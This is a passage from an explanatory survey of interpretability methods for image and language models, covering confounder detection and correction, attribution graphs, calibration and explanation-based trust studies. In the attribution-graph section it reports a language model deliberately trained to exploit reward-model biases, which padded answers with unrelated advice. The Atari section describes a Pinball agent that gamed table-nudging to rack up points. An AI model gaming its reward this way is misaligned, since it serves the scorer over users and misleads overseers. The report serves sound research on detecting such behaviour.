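| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues report that uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the faulty networks with any method. Informed participants rejected them only when they used concept scores and the confounder was visible. Concept scores have an advantage here because someone has to choose the tag as a concept before the method can score it.

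Each of the three explanations still lowered uninformed participants' median rating of faulty networks from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference. SmoothGrad and concept scores left the rating for sound networks at 4, so participants seem to have noticed something wrong with the faulty ones, though not enough to reject them. Influential images also lowered the rating for sound networks to 3, which looks more like general doubt than detection. The study covered only dog breeds, and a radiologist might recognize an irrelevant tag on an X-ray more easily than an ordinary participant recognizes a suspicious dog photograph.

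Adebayo and colleagues also tried ACE, which finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and blur, so users would still need to know what to look for.

### Signs of a fault that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations contain more information than this. They replaced the human viewer with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the network being explained is faulty. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy, so guessing gives 50%.

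For each confounder, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognize simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time on flat shapes and 99–100% of the time on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was at least 98% accurate even for images that lacked the confounder and belonged to classes it had never accompanied. People could see no obvious sign of a fault in the maps for those images.

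This result contradicts a strong reading of Adebayo and colleagues' work, that the maps contain no information about an unknown confounder, but not the finding that people failed to detect one. The classifier had learned from many faulty networks with the same planted confounder, and someone auditing one network for an unknown confounder has no such collection. The method may be useful for testing whether a network has a familiar fault, but the experiment doesn't show that it can discover a new one.

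Cardozo and colleagues also criticize the similarity scores. They made ideal maps, which highlighted exactly the right features, and random ones. The similarity score barely distinguished them, giving the ideal maps a similarity to the correct map of 1.000 and the random ones 0.965. Their own score separated them more clearly, with 82% for the ideal maps and 51% for the random ones. However, Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity below 0.00023 for two random images, so SSIM seems to depend heavily on the images and settings. This criticism is a good reason to distrust small differences between the similarity scores in Adebayo and colleagues' study, but it does not affect the participants' ratings.

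### Automatic discovery in 2026

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on much harder data than the horse photographs. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images and a confounder that almost perfectly predicted the class, so the rarest combinations of class and confounder had just ten images each. They wanted SpRAy to divide each class into images with and without the confounder.

SpRAy grouped images by confounder almost perfectly for synthetic squares, where the confounder was a bright or dark background. It did poorly on photographs of faces with a watermark that varied in opacity. In one version, only ten unsmiling faces had a strong watermark. SpRAy assigned 30 faces to this group, and only six belonged there. When the confounder was the person's gender and the task was to recognize blond hair, Delzer and Bender could not obtain usable groups.

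The grouping also took a lot of human effort. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable results, so the researchers tried many settings and drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional maps. They knew the right answer, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have reproduced their best groups.

Some of SpRAy's failures still revealed patterns in the data. In microscope images of tissue, it grouped together images with a black bar instead of separating the two hospitals. In the blond-hair task, it grouped faces by background colour. These groups were useless for the planned experiment, but someone searching for unknown confounders would want to know about them.

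In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for confounders in the connections between a vision transformer's internal features. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses the features of one layer to help reconstruct what later layers compute. Its weights show how strongly one feature tends to influence another. For a chosen class, they then look for features that strongly influence the class but are rarely active in its images.

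In an ImageNet-trained transformer, the method identified graffiti as a confounder for freight cars and bird feeders as a confounder for hummingbirds. Researchers had previously found both by inspecting features themselves. The paper shows only these two classes, so it does not establish how many confounders the method misses or how many of its suggestions are wrong. A person still has to work out what each feature represents.

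A more basic weakness of the search rule is that it can mistake a common confounder for a genuine feature. It classifies a feature as genuine if it influences the class strongly and is often active in the class's images. In the earlier table of tagged images, 96% of the images with the object carried the tag. If the same were true of the images used for the search, the method would classify the tag as genuine. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by combining images from three datasets, but this doesn't help if all three contain the same confounder.

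Sparse autoencoders can also help find confounders. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) automatically identified confounders among the features of a sparse autoencoder for CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The researchers then trained the network to rely less on these features, and report that accuracy in its worst group reached the ceiling. This is good evidence that autoencoder features can help correct for a confounder in X-ray images. But measuring accuracy in the worst group requires group labels, so the test involved a confounder that the researchers could already identify.

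### Correcting what the picture reveals

Finding a confounder is useful only if someone can act on it. Delzer and Bender compared five ways to correct a network:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small set in which every combination of class and confounder is equally common.
- Group DRO trains the whole network with extra emphasis on the groups where it makes the largest errors.
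- P-ClArC finds the direction in the activations that represents the confounder and gives every image the same value along it.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty if its output responds to changes along that direction.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits images until the network changes its answer. A teacher identifies edits that changed the confounder but not the true class, and these images join the training set with their original labels.

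Of the five methods, all but DFR and Group DRO use explanations. The table shows accuracy on some of the datasets, averaged over the four combinations of class and confounder. In the "balanced" versions, the confounder is equally common overall but strongly linked to the class. In the "one rare group" version, only one combination is rare.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
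|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, balanced | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Tissue, balanced | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tissue, one rare group | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

An explanation-based method did best in eight of the nine settings Delzer and Bender tested, and CFKD did best in six. But CFKD had an advantage because they replaced the human expert meant to act as its teacher with a network trained on data without the confounder. The other methods had no access to such a network. Bender also led the work that introduced CFKD. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to retrain on a few of the original training images, although its developers recommend separate data.

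The first four methods also need labels showing which images contain the confounder. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy's groups instead of the true labels, the corrections usually worked less well. On the ovarian follicles, SpRAy's grouping errors lowered RR-ClArC's accuracy from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the 72.5% of the uncorrected network.

Removing a confounder also does not teach the network the right feature. P-ClArC replaces the activations a with

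a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

where v is the confounder's direction, with length 1, and z is the average activation of images without the confounder. For the toy classifier, v is (0, 1) and the second number in z is 0. The tagged object's activations change from (0.4, 1.5) to (0.4, 0), and its probability falls from 92% to 35%. The classifier no longer responds to tags, but it now answers "no object" for every image. On the new source in the earlier table, its accuracy would stay at 50%. It would have to retrain its remaining weights to recognize the object.

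Chen and colleagues had more success with CLIP because its features already contained useful information about birds. They used Waterbirds, a dataset that mostly shows waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and removed features that appeared in the circuit for only one of the two backgrounds. Accuracy on waterbirds shown on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds shown on land fell from 98% to 95%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features reduced accuracy on waterbirds shown on land to 22%, so the choice of features mattered. The comparison does not include landbirds on water, the other mismatch between bird and background.

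Fel and colleagues leave the confounder in the activations and train the network not to use it. They add a penalty to the training error:

loss = task error + λ × average of (influence of the confounder on the output)²

This is a more precise aim than deleting the feature, because a network may need to represent something for one purpose without using it for another.

### From a suspicious map to a tested correction

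The successes and failures support using visualizations to identify possible confounders, then changing the input to test them.

1. Survey many images of every class. Include correct and incorrect predictions, and use clustering to find unusual groups of maps. The padding strips appeared only in such a survey.
2. State a specific hypothesis, such as "a tag in the lower left corner raises the horse score". A vague suspicion about the background doesn't determine what to change.
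3. Intervene on the suspected feature. Remove it from images that have it and add it to images that do not, while keeping everything else the same. As a control, add a neutral patch of the same size, since any unfamiliar patch might disturb the network. For a feature that people cannot see, change how the software resizes, compresses or pads the whole image.
4. Measure the change over many images. Adebayo and colleagues' test for faulty networks is suitable here: take images that the network does not assign to the suspected class, add the feature, and count how many predictions switch to that class. If few switch and removing the feature has little effect, the map was probably a false alarm or the feature plays only a small part.
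5. Correct the cause. The most direct remedy is to collect or create images in which the feature no longer predicts the label. If that is impossible, change the network's activations or its training objective, and check the quality of any automatically generated labels first.
6. Retest by repeating the same intervention on new images, and measure accuracy separately with and without the feature. Also test the network on data from another source, then survey its maps again, because it may have replaced one confounder with another.

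A cleaner map is not enough to confirm that a correction worked. Fel and colleagues found that training against a feature can change how the network represents it, so a detector fitted before the correction may miss the feature afterwards. One can still test the corrected classifier by pasting the tag into a photograph of a car and checking whether it reports a horse.

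## Explaining why a network works or fails

Pasting a tag into a photograph of a car tests the explanation that the tag makes the classifier output "horse". Other explanations should meet the same standard. A good one lets a person predict what the network will do with new inputs, or change the network and get the expected result.

### What an explanation has to achieve

For the toy classifier, the explanation "it mostly detects the tag" passes both tests. It correctly predicts that the classifier will miss an untagged object and report an object when only a tag is present. It also correctly predicts that setting the tag unit's output weight to zero will remove most of the tagged object's score, which falls from 3.4 to 0.4.

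If a network is usually right, people can predict most of its answers without understanding how it works. A person who wrongly believed that the tag classifier detects objects would still predict 96% of its answers on the original source in the earlier table, but only 50% on the new source, where tags are unrelated to objects. A useful test therefore needs inputs for which rival explanations imply different answers, and a comparison group that receives no explanation.

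It also matters whether an explanation is about one output, one component or the classifier's overall performance. The tagged object gets a high score because the tag contributes 3.0 of its 3.4 points. The tag unit stays at zero until the tag is 25% visible and then rises steadily. The classifier is 96% accurate on the original source because tags and objects go together in 96% of those images. Knowing exactly how the tag unit works isn't enough to estimate this accuracy, which also depends on the images.

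### A repair guided by pictures

Zeiler and Fergus used pictures to find out why a network was less accurate than it could be. They retrained AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition, to within 0.1 percentage points of its published error rate. Its first-layer filters matched very fine and very coarse patterns but few of intermediate width (the middle frequencies). The deconvnet's pictures of second-layer units also showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart.

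Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride, the number of pixels that a filter moves between positions. If an image contains stripes that repeat every 5 pixels and a filter samples them with a stride of 4, successive samples fall 0, 4, 3, 2 and 1 pixels into the pattern, then start again at 0. The output therefore repeats every 20 pixels, and later layers receive broad stripes that do not exist in the image. With a stride of 2, the samples are close enough together to preserve the true spacing.

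They therefore made the filters smaller and halved the stride. The table shows error rates on ImageNet's validation images. Top-5 error allows five guesses per image.

| | Retrained AlexNet | Revised network |
|---|---|---|
| Width of first-layer filters | 11 pixels | 7 pixels |
| First-layer stride | 4 pixels | 2 pixels |
| Top-1 error | 40.5% | 38.4% |
| Top-5 error | 18.1% | 16.5% |

After the repair, the aliasing disappeared from the second-layer pictures and fewer first-layer filters were "dead", as expected from the diagnosis. Accuracy also improved.

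An error rate of 18.1% doesn't show which of a network's many settings to change. Trial and error might have led to the same design, but training the revised network took about 12 days on one graphics processor, so a picture that narrowed the search to the first layer could save months.

The lower error is weaker evidence that the diagnosis was right. Halving the stride gives each filter about four times as many positions, and the extra detail might have helped even without aliasing. The revised network also had a stride of 2 in its second layer and denser connections in layers 3 to 5, and Zeiler and Fergus did not measure the effect of each change separately. A fair test of the pictures would be to give two teams the same number of training runs, show the pictures to only one, and compare the resulting networks.

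Other findings in the paper did not depend on visualization. Enlarging layers 3 to 5 of the revised network lowered its top-5 error further, to 16.0%. Zeiler and Fergus also removed layers from AlexNet and retrained it to find out which ones mattered. The top-5 error rose to 22.1% without layers 3 and 4, to 22.4% without layers 6 and 7, and to 50.1% without all four. They concluded that overall depth was more important than any single section.

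### Strategies in Atari games

Lapuschkin and colleagues used relevance maps to study networks that play Atari video games. These networks receive the pixels on the screen and choose an action. Their scores measure how well they play but don't show how they choose their actions.

One network played Pinball better than people do. People normally keep the ball in play with two flippers. After long training, the network's maps highlighted a few high-scoring switches and no longer highlighted the flippers, so the researchers looked at the games to see how it was playing. The network moved the ball close to a switch without using the flippers, then nudged the virtual table so that the ball passed back and forth over the switch indefinitely. The game penalizes excessive nudging by "tilting" the table, but the network stayed below the limit.

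The recorded games answered the question raised by the maps. Anyone who watched the games could have noticed the trick, but an excellent score gives little reason to watch. The explanation also implies, as Lapuschkin and colleagues point out, that the network would do badly if an update to the game prevented excessive nudging. Lowering the tilt limit would test this directly.

In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The researchers followed the network's attention to each object during training with a ratio:

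relative relevance = average relevance of the object's pixels / average relevance of all pixels on the screen

A ratio of 3 means that the object's pixels were three times as relevant as the average pixel. Across six training runs, the emphasis was on the ball at first, the paddle became more relevant as the network learned to aim, and the emphasis finally moved to the tunnels at the sides of the wall. By then the network had learned to dig these tunnels, an efficient strategy that people also use.

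This is good evidence about the order in which the network learned to use parts of the screen. It would be stronger if someone had filled in a tunnel on the screen and checked whether the network chose a different action.

### Can people predict what a unit will do?

Researchers have tested the prediction criterion most thoroughly for single units. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) examines whether synthetic images help people predict a unit's response to photographs. It adapts a test that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017, in which people guess a model's output from an input and an explanation.

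Each unit was one activation map of an Inception network, averaged over all positions. Participants saw reference images that activated the unit most and least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either real photographs or synthetic images made with the method in the Distill article *Feature Visualization*.

The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs and close to 50% without reference images. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. Units that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones.

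Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mainly want to understand how networks respond to natural inputs. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for that purpose, but the experiment does not test how well people can predict responses to unusual inputs, such as a tag with no object.

Synthetic images are also supposed to isolate the cause of a response. Photographs that show a dog's eyes usually show the rest of its face, so a viewer can't easily tell which of the two activates a unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim with 323 crowd workers in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch reduced the unit's activation as much as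 possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

| Reference images | Correct choice between two photographs | Correct choice between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

In the patch test, synthetic images were no better than photographs. Showing both kinds together, or blurring everything in the photographs except the most important part, gave about the same accuracy. Even the two researchers who designed the test did only 1–6 percentage points better than the crowd workers.

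Without reference images, people guessed correctly 60% of the time. A simple rule that requires no knowledge of the unit, choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible, was right 63% of the time. The pictures improved on that rule by only about four points. The task may underestimate people's understanding, because a fixed square cannot always cover exactly the relevant feature, and accuracy tended to be higher when the effects of the two patches differed more clearly.

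In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test with two different photographs on nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time with photographs as references. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and vision transformers and ConvNeXt were slightly harder. Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did for every network tested with both.

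In these experiments, the test photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activations. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme test photographs for two networks, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with synthetic images. The strongly activating test photographs still activated the unit more than 99% of the dataset did. Participants had learned to recognize the inputs that activated a unit most, but they could not predict its behaviour much beyond them. This fits the proof by Geirhos and colleagues that knowing a unit's extremes does not guarantee better predictions elsewhere.

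### Following the steps in a language model

Even a perfect description of every unit would not explain how the units work together. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that an ideal explanation would extract the whole causal chain from input to output, but that no such explanation was available. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced parts of this chain in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model Anthropic released in October 2024.

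They drew attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps that lead from one prompt to one word of the answer. The companion paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the layers that process information at each word. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run the model on a prompt and record which features are active. Wherever the imitation differs from the original, add an "error node" that makes up the difference. Keep the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, as they were in the original run.
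3. Draw an arrow from each feature to the later features and outputs that it affects, and compute its strength.
4. Remove nodes and arrows that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
5. Label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar features by hand.

The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

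A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the first feature and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. In the toy classifier, the arrows to the score would have the same strengths as the two units' contributions, 0.4 and 3.0. The arrows that reach a feature add up to its input, so the graph accounts for each feature's activity on that prompt.

The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have memorized the link between the two cities or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas, and the graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin", and "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin".

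The graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model named something other than a capital. They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The memorized route alone could not easily explain that answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

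A graph also helped explain a fault in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. When a user asked for top law schools, the model listed them and then usually changed the subject. Of 50 sampled answers, 42% urged the user to call 911 if they witnessed a crime, and 56% urged the user to vote. The graph traced this behaviour partly to features that represented reward-model biases. Suppressing those features reduced the two figures to 6% and 0%.

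These experiments meet the second criterion because changing the model had the expected effect, but the check is coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, tried the change at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues removed individual features and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were a good but inexact guide. Predictions were much less accurate many layers after a change than a few layers after it.

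### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say the graphs revealed only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are successes, so they show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

The transcoder reproduces the original model imperfectly. Its average reconstruction error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a smaller, 18-layer model, replacing the original layers with the transcoder preserved the most likely next word for only half of the test prompts. Error nodes reduce the mismatch for a particular prompt, but nobody can interpret these nodes. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt through features.

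The graph also doesn't explain how attention patterns form, because it treats them as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had recognized 1945 as correct, which happened in the attention patterns.

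Several groups have since re-implemented the method for openly available models, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. It also treats attention as fixed, so its graphs show where information flows but not why the model attends where it does. It analyses features only from the first 16 of the generator's 57 blocks, and the graphs omit effects that appear only in later blocks.

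*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* raised a more basic objection in 2026, using a small logical model whose real steps were known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections that produced the same behaviour. Training encouraged this because it penalizes active features, and the one-step connections need fewer of them. If this happened with the Dallas prompt, the graph could omit "Texas" even though the model used it. The paper found only preliminary evidence of the problem in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues had already seen a possible case, in which a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer version did not.

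*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model into parts differently but also draws attribution graphs, and it describes its explanations as incomplete. Nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph alone, because the graph records how strongly the parts influenced one another but not the full rule for how they interact. The graph's gradient-based arrows can also understate influence when attention is saturated, the same problem that integrated gradients address in image classifiers.

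A correct graph may still be hard to understand. *ADAG* (2026) notes that much work remains after researchers have found and verified a circuit, and uses a language model to describe the circuit's parts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. It warns that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and says it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

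People cannot check millions of features, so language models now do much of the work in the prediction test. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which one model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and the description is scored by how well it helps predict the feature's activity. One newer system made this about 150 times cheaper. However, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found structural shortcuts in public evaluation data that could inflate the scores. Similarly, human participants in the patch test were right 60% of the time without seeing any reference images. Automated tests need the same comparison, with the description removed or replaced by another feature's.

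## Judging how far a prediction can be trusted

A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a network usually can't investigate the network and has to decide whether to act on this one answer. The doctor may see a probability with a heatmap next to it. Model calibration is how well the network's probabilities match its accuracy, while trust calibration is how well the doctor's reliance on the network matches its reliability. Either can be good while the other is poor. A doctor might follow a well-calibrated network even when it gives a diagnosis a probability of only 55%, or learn to rely less on a network that is always too confident.

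### Whether the probabilities match the accuracy

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(the prediction is correct, given confidence p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Confidence is the probability that the network gives to the class it chooses. Nobody can check this condition for every value of p with a finite number of images, so researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, and a perfectly calibrated network's plot follows the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

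ECE = sum over bins of [ (predictions in the bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin| ]

Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions. For 600 of them its average confidence is 95%, and 540 (90%) are right. For the other 400 its average confidence is 70%, and 240 (60%) are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 5 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the group's share of the predictions, so it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

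Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network on the same photographs. The older design's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. One likely reason is that training continues to raise confidence after the network has learned to classify almost every training image. If the network gives the correct class probability p, the usual penalty is −ln(p), which falls from 0.105 at 90% to 0.010 at 99%, so raising the probability still reduces the penalty. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

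A simple remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every class score by the same number T before softmax:

p(class k) = e^(score of k / T) / sum of e^(score of j / T) over all classes j

Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of held-out labelled images. In the earlier example, with a score of 2 for dog and −1 for cat, setting T = 2 lowers the probability of dog from 95% to 82%. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, the method does not affect accuracy. Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective on most datasets.

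### A calibrated network that relies on a tag

A network can be perfectly calibrated on a test set even if it relies on a confounder. Suppose a network predicts "object" when an image contains a tag and "no object" otherwise, always with 90% confidence. Its calibration is perfect if 90% of the test images contain either both the tag and the object or neither.

| Images | Test set | Correct | New site | Correct |
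|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag agrees with label | 900 | 900 | 600 | 600 |
| Tag disagrees with label | 100 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 60% |

On the test set, accuracy equals confidence, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. At the new site, the same network's confidence is still 90%, but only 60% of its predictions are right, so the ECE is 30 percentage points. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the calibration and test images come from the same distribution, which is not true here.

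The table also shows that calibration holds only on average. Even on the test set, the network misclassifies every image whose tag does not match its label, each with 90% confidence.

Developers could repeat the temperature scaling with labelled images from the new site. For two classes, T = 5.4 would lower every probability from 90% to 60% and return the ECE to about zero. Users would then know to be careful, but they still couldn't tell the 600 right answers from the 400 wrong ones, because all 1,000 would have the same probability.

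Confident errors also occur in real calibrated networks. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes a search for such errors in image classifiers. The researchers first applied temperature scaling to every classifier so that the errors they found would reflect systematic mistakes instead of poor calibration. A calibrated network may be wrong about one in every hundred predictions it makes with 99% confidence, and calibration doesn't require these errors to be scattered at random.

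### High confidence without a sound basis

Adversarial examples are a more drastic case of a network's confidence not matching the evidence. In the panda example from the FAU lecture, adding faint noise to the photograph took the network from 57% confidence in the right answer to 99.3% in a wrong one, even though the photograph still showed a panda.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives a fast way to compute such noise:

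new image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to the pixels)

Each pixel value changes by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error. As in the search for synthetic images, many tiny shifts can add up to a large change in the scores.

The paper also reports that a shallow classifier misclassified 99.9% of handwritten digits altered with ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A more complex network misclassified 89.4% of them, but its average confidence was 97.6%, so a user who trusted it would have been misled more strongly.

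### What a picture could add

A visualization can show whether a prediction rests on the right kind of evidence, while a probability only combines all the evidence into one number. If the tag network's maps highlighted the tag, a viewer would have a reason to distrust its predictions at the new site before anyone had measured its accuracy there.

*Grad-CAM* describes a network trained to distinguish doctors from nurses in photographs from an image search engine. It did well on held-out images from the same source, but the maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor photographs and women in 93% of the nurse photographs. On a more balanced test set, the network was right 82% of the time and mistook several female doctors for nurses. The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors to the training data, keeping its size the same, and accuracy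 on such a test set rose to 90%, as expected. The maps had identified a plausible cause of the errors that the network's probabilities could not have revealed.

However, a network can use the right kind of evidence and still give a wrong answer. The same paper examined photographs that a network had misclassified and found that many seemingly unreasonable answers had reasonable-looking maps. For example, a network may look at a dog's face and name the wrong breed. Afroogh and colleagues point out that a radiologist who has already found a breast lesion needs to decide whether to take a biopsy, and an accurate map that highlights the lesion doesn't help with that decision. They also cite Cynthia Rudin's example of a photograph for which the map explaining the answer "husky" was almost the same as the map explaining the answer "flute".

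Adversarial images show the same limit. The Grad-CAM researchers altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a network labelled it an airliner with a probability above 99.99% and gave the two animals almost none. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals, which the researchers present as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust. For someone deciding whether to believe "airliner", the result means that a map can show where the evidence for a class lies even when the network gives that class almost no probability.

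Occlusion maps should expose some attacks more easily than others. FAU describes a printed sticker that makes several networks label a banana as a toaster. Covering the sticker should restore the original label, so an occlusion map could reveal that the sticker caused the error. The map would be much less useful against noise that covers the whole photograph, because no single region is responsible.

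### Early studies of trust

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and reported encouraging early experiments with people. It distinguished trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably in use. For images, LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels and greys out random selections of them. It then fits a weighted sum of the visible patches to the network's outputs, giving more influence to versions closer to the original, and displays the patches with the largest weights.

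Researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf was in snow and no husky was, so it learned to detect snow. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs.

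| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations helped the students identify the confounder, and the rise from 12 to 25 students is too large to dismiss. The fall in trust is harder to interpret. All the students saw a bad classifier, so we cannot tell whether the explanations would also have reduced trust in a good one. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and a second look might have helped some students notice the snow. The blinded study of dog-breed networks by Adebayo and colleagues included both sound and faulty networks. Saliency maps lowered participants' ratings of the faulty ones, but not enough for participants to reject them.

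Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a stronger test with text, in which people's choices could be checked against a right answer. One classifier was 94.0% accurate on held-out newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, but only 57.3% accurate on web pages on the same subjects. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many misleading words, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages. Crowd workers who saw explanations from both, with the influential words highlighted, were good at choosing the better one. However, words such as "Posting" and "Host" are easier to recognize as irrelevant than most visual confounders.

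In the Grad-CAM study, 54 crowd workers rated which of two image networks seemed more reliable, judging from the maps alone. VGG-16 had a mean average precision of 79.09% and AlexNet 69.20%, but the study used only photographs that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so both kinds of map led people towards the more accurate network.

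This result meets a modest standard for trust calibration, which is that people trust better models more. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) test for this in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* because they consider it practically impossible to verify that a person's trust exactly matches a system's trustworthiness. But the Grad-CAM study compared only one pair of networks, so the workers may have preferred VGG-16's maps for their appearance. Most of the preference also appeared with guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights. Every prediction was right, so the experiment could not test whether maps help people reject wrong ones.

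*Grad-CAM++* (2017), a follow-up to Grad-CAM, treated trust as a goal in itself. Thirteen people compared maps from the two methods for 250 photographs and chose the map that best described the object. Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69 and Grad-CAM 56.08, with the rest tied, and the researchers concluded that the new method inspires greater trust in the model. But both methods explained the same network, so any extra trust could not reflect a difference in the network's reliability.

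### Tests against known accuracy

A better experiment gives people both good and bad predictions and measures whether explanations help them respond differently to the two. Jabbour and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomized study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

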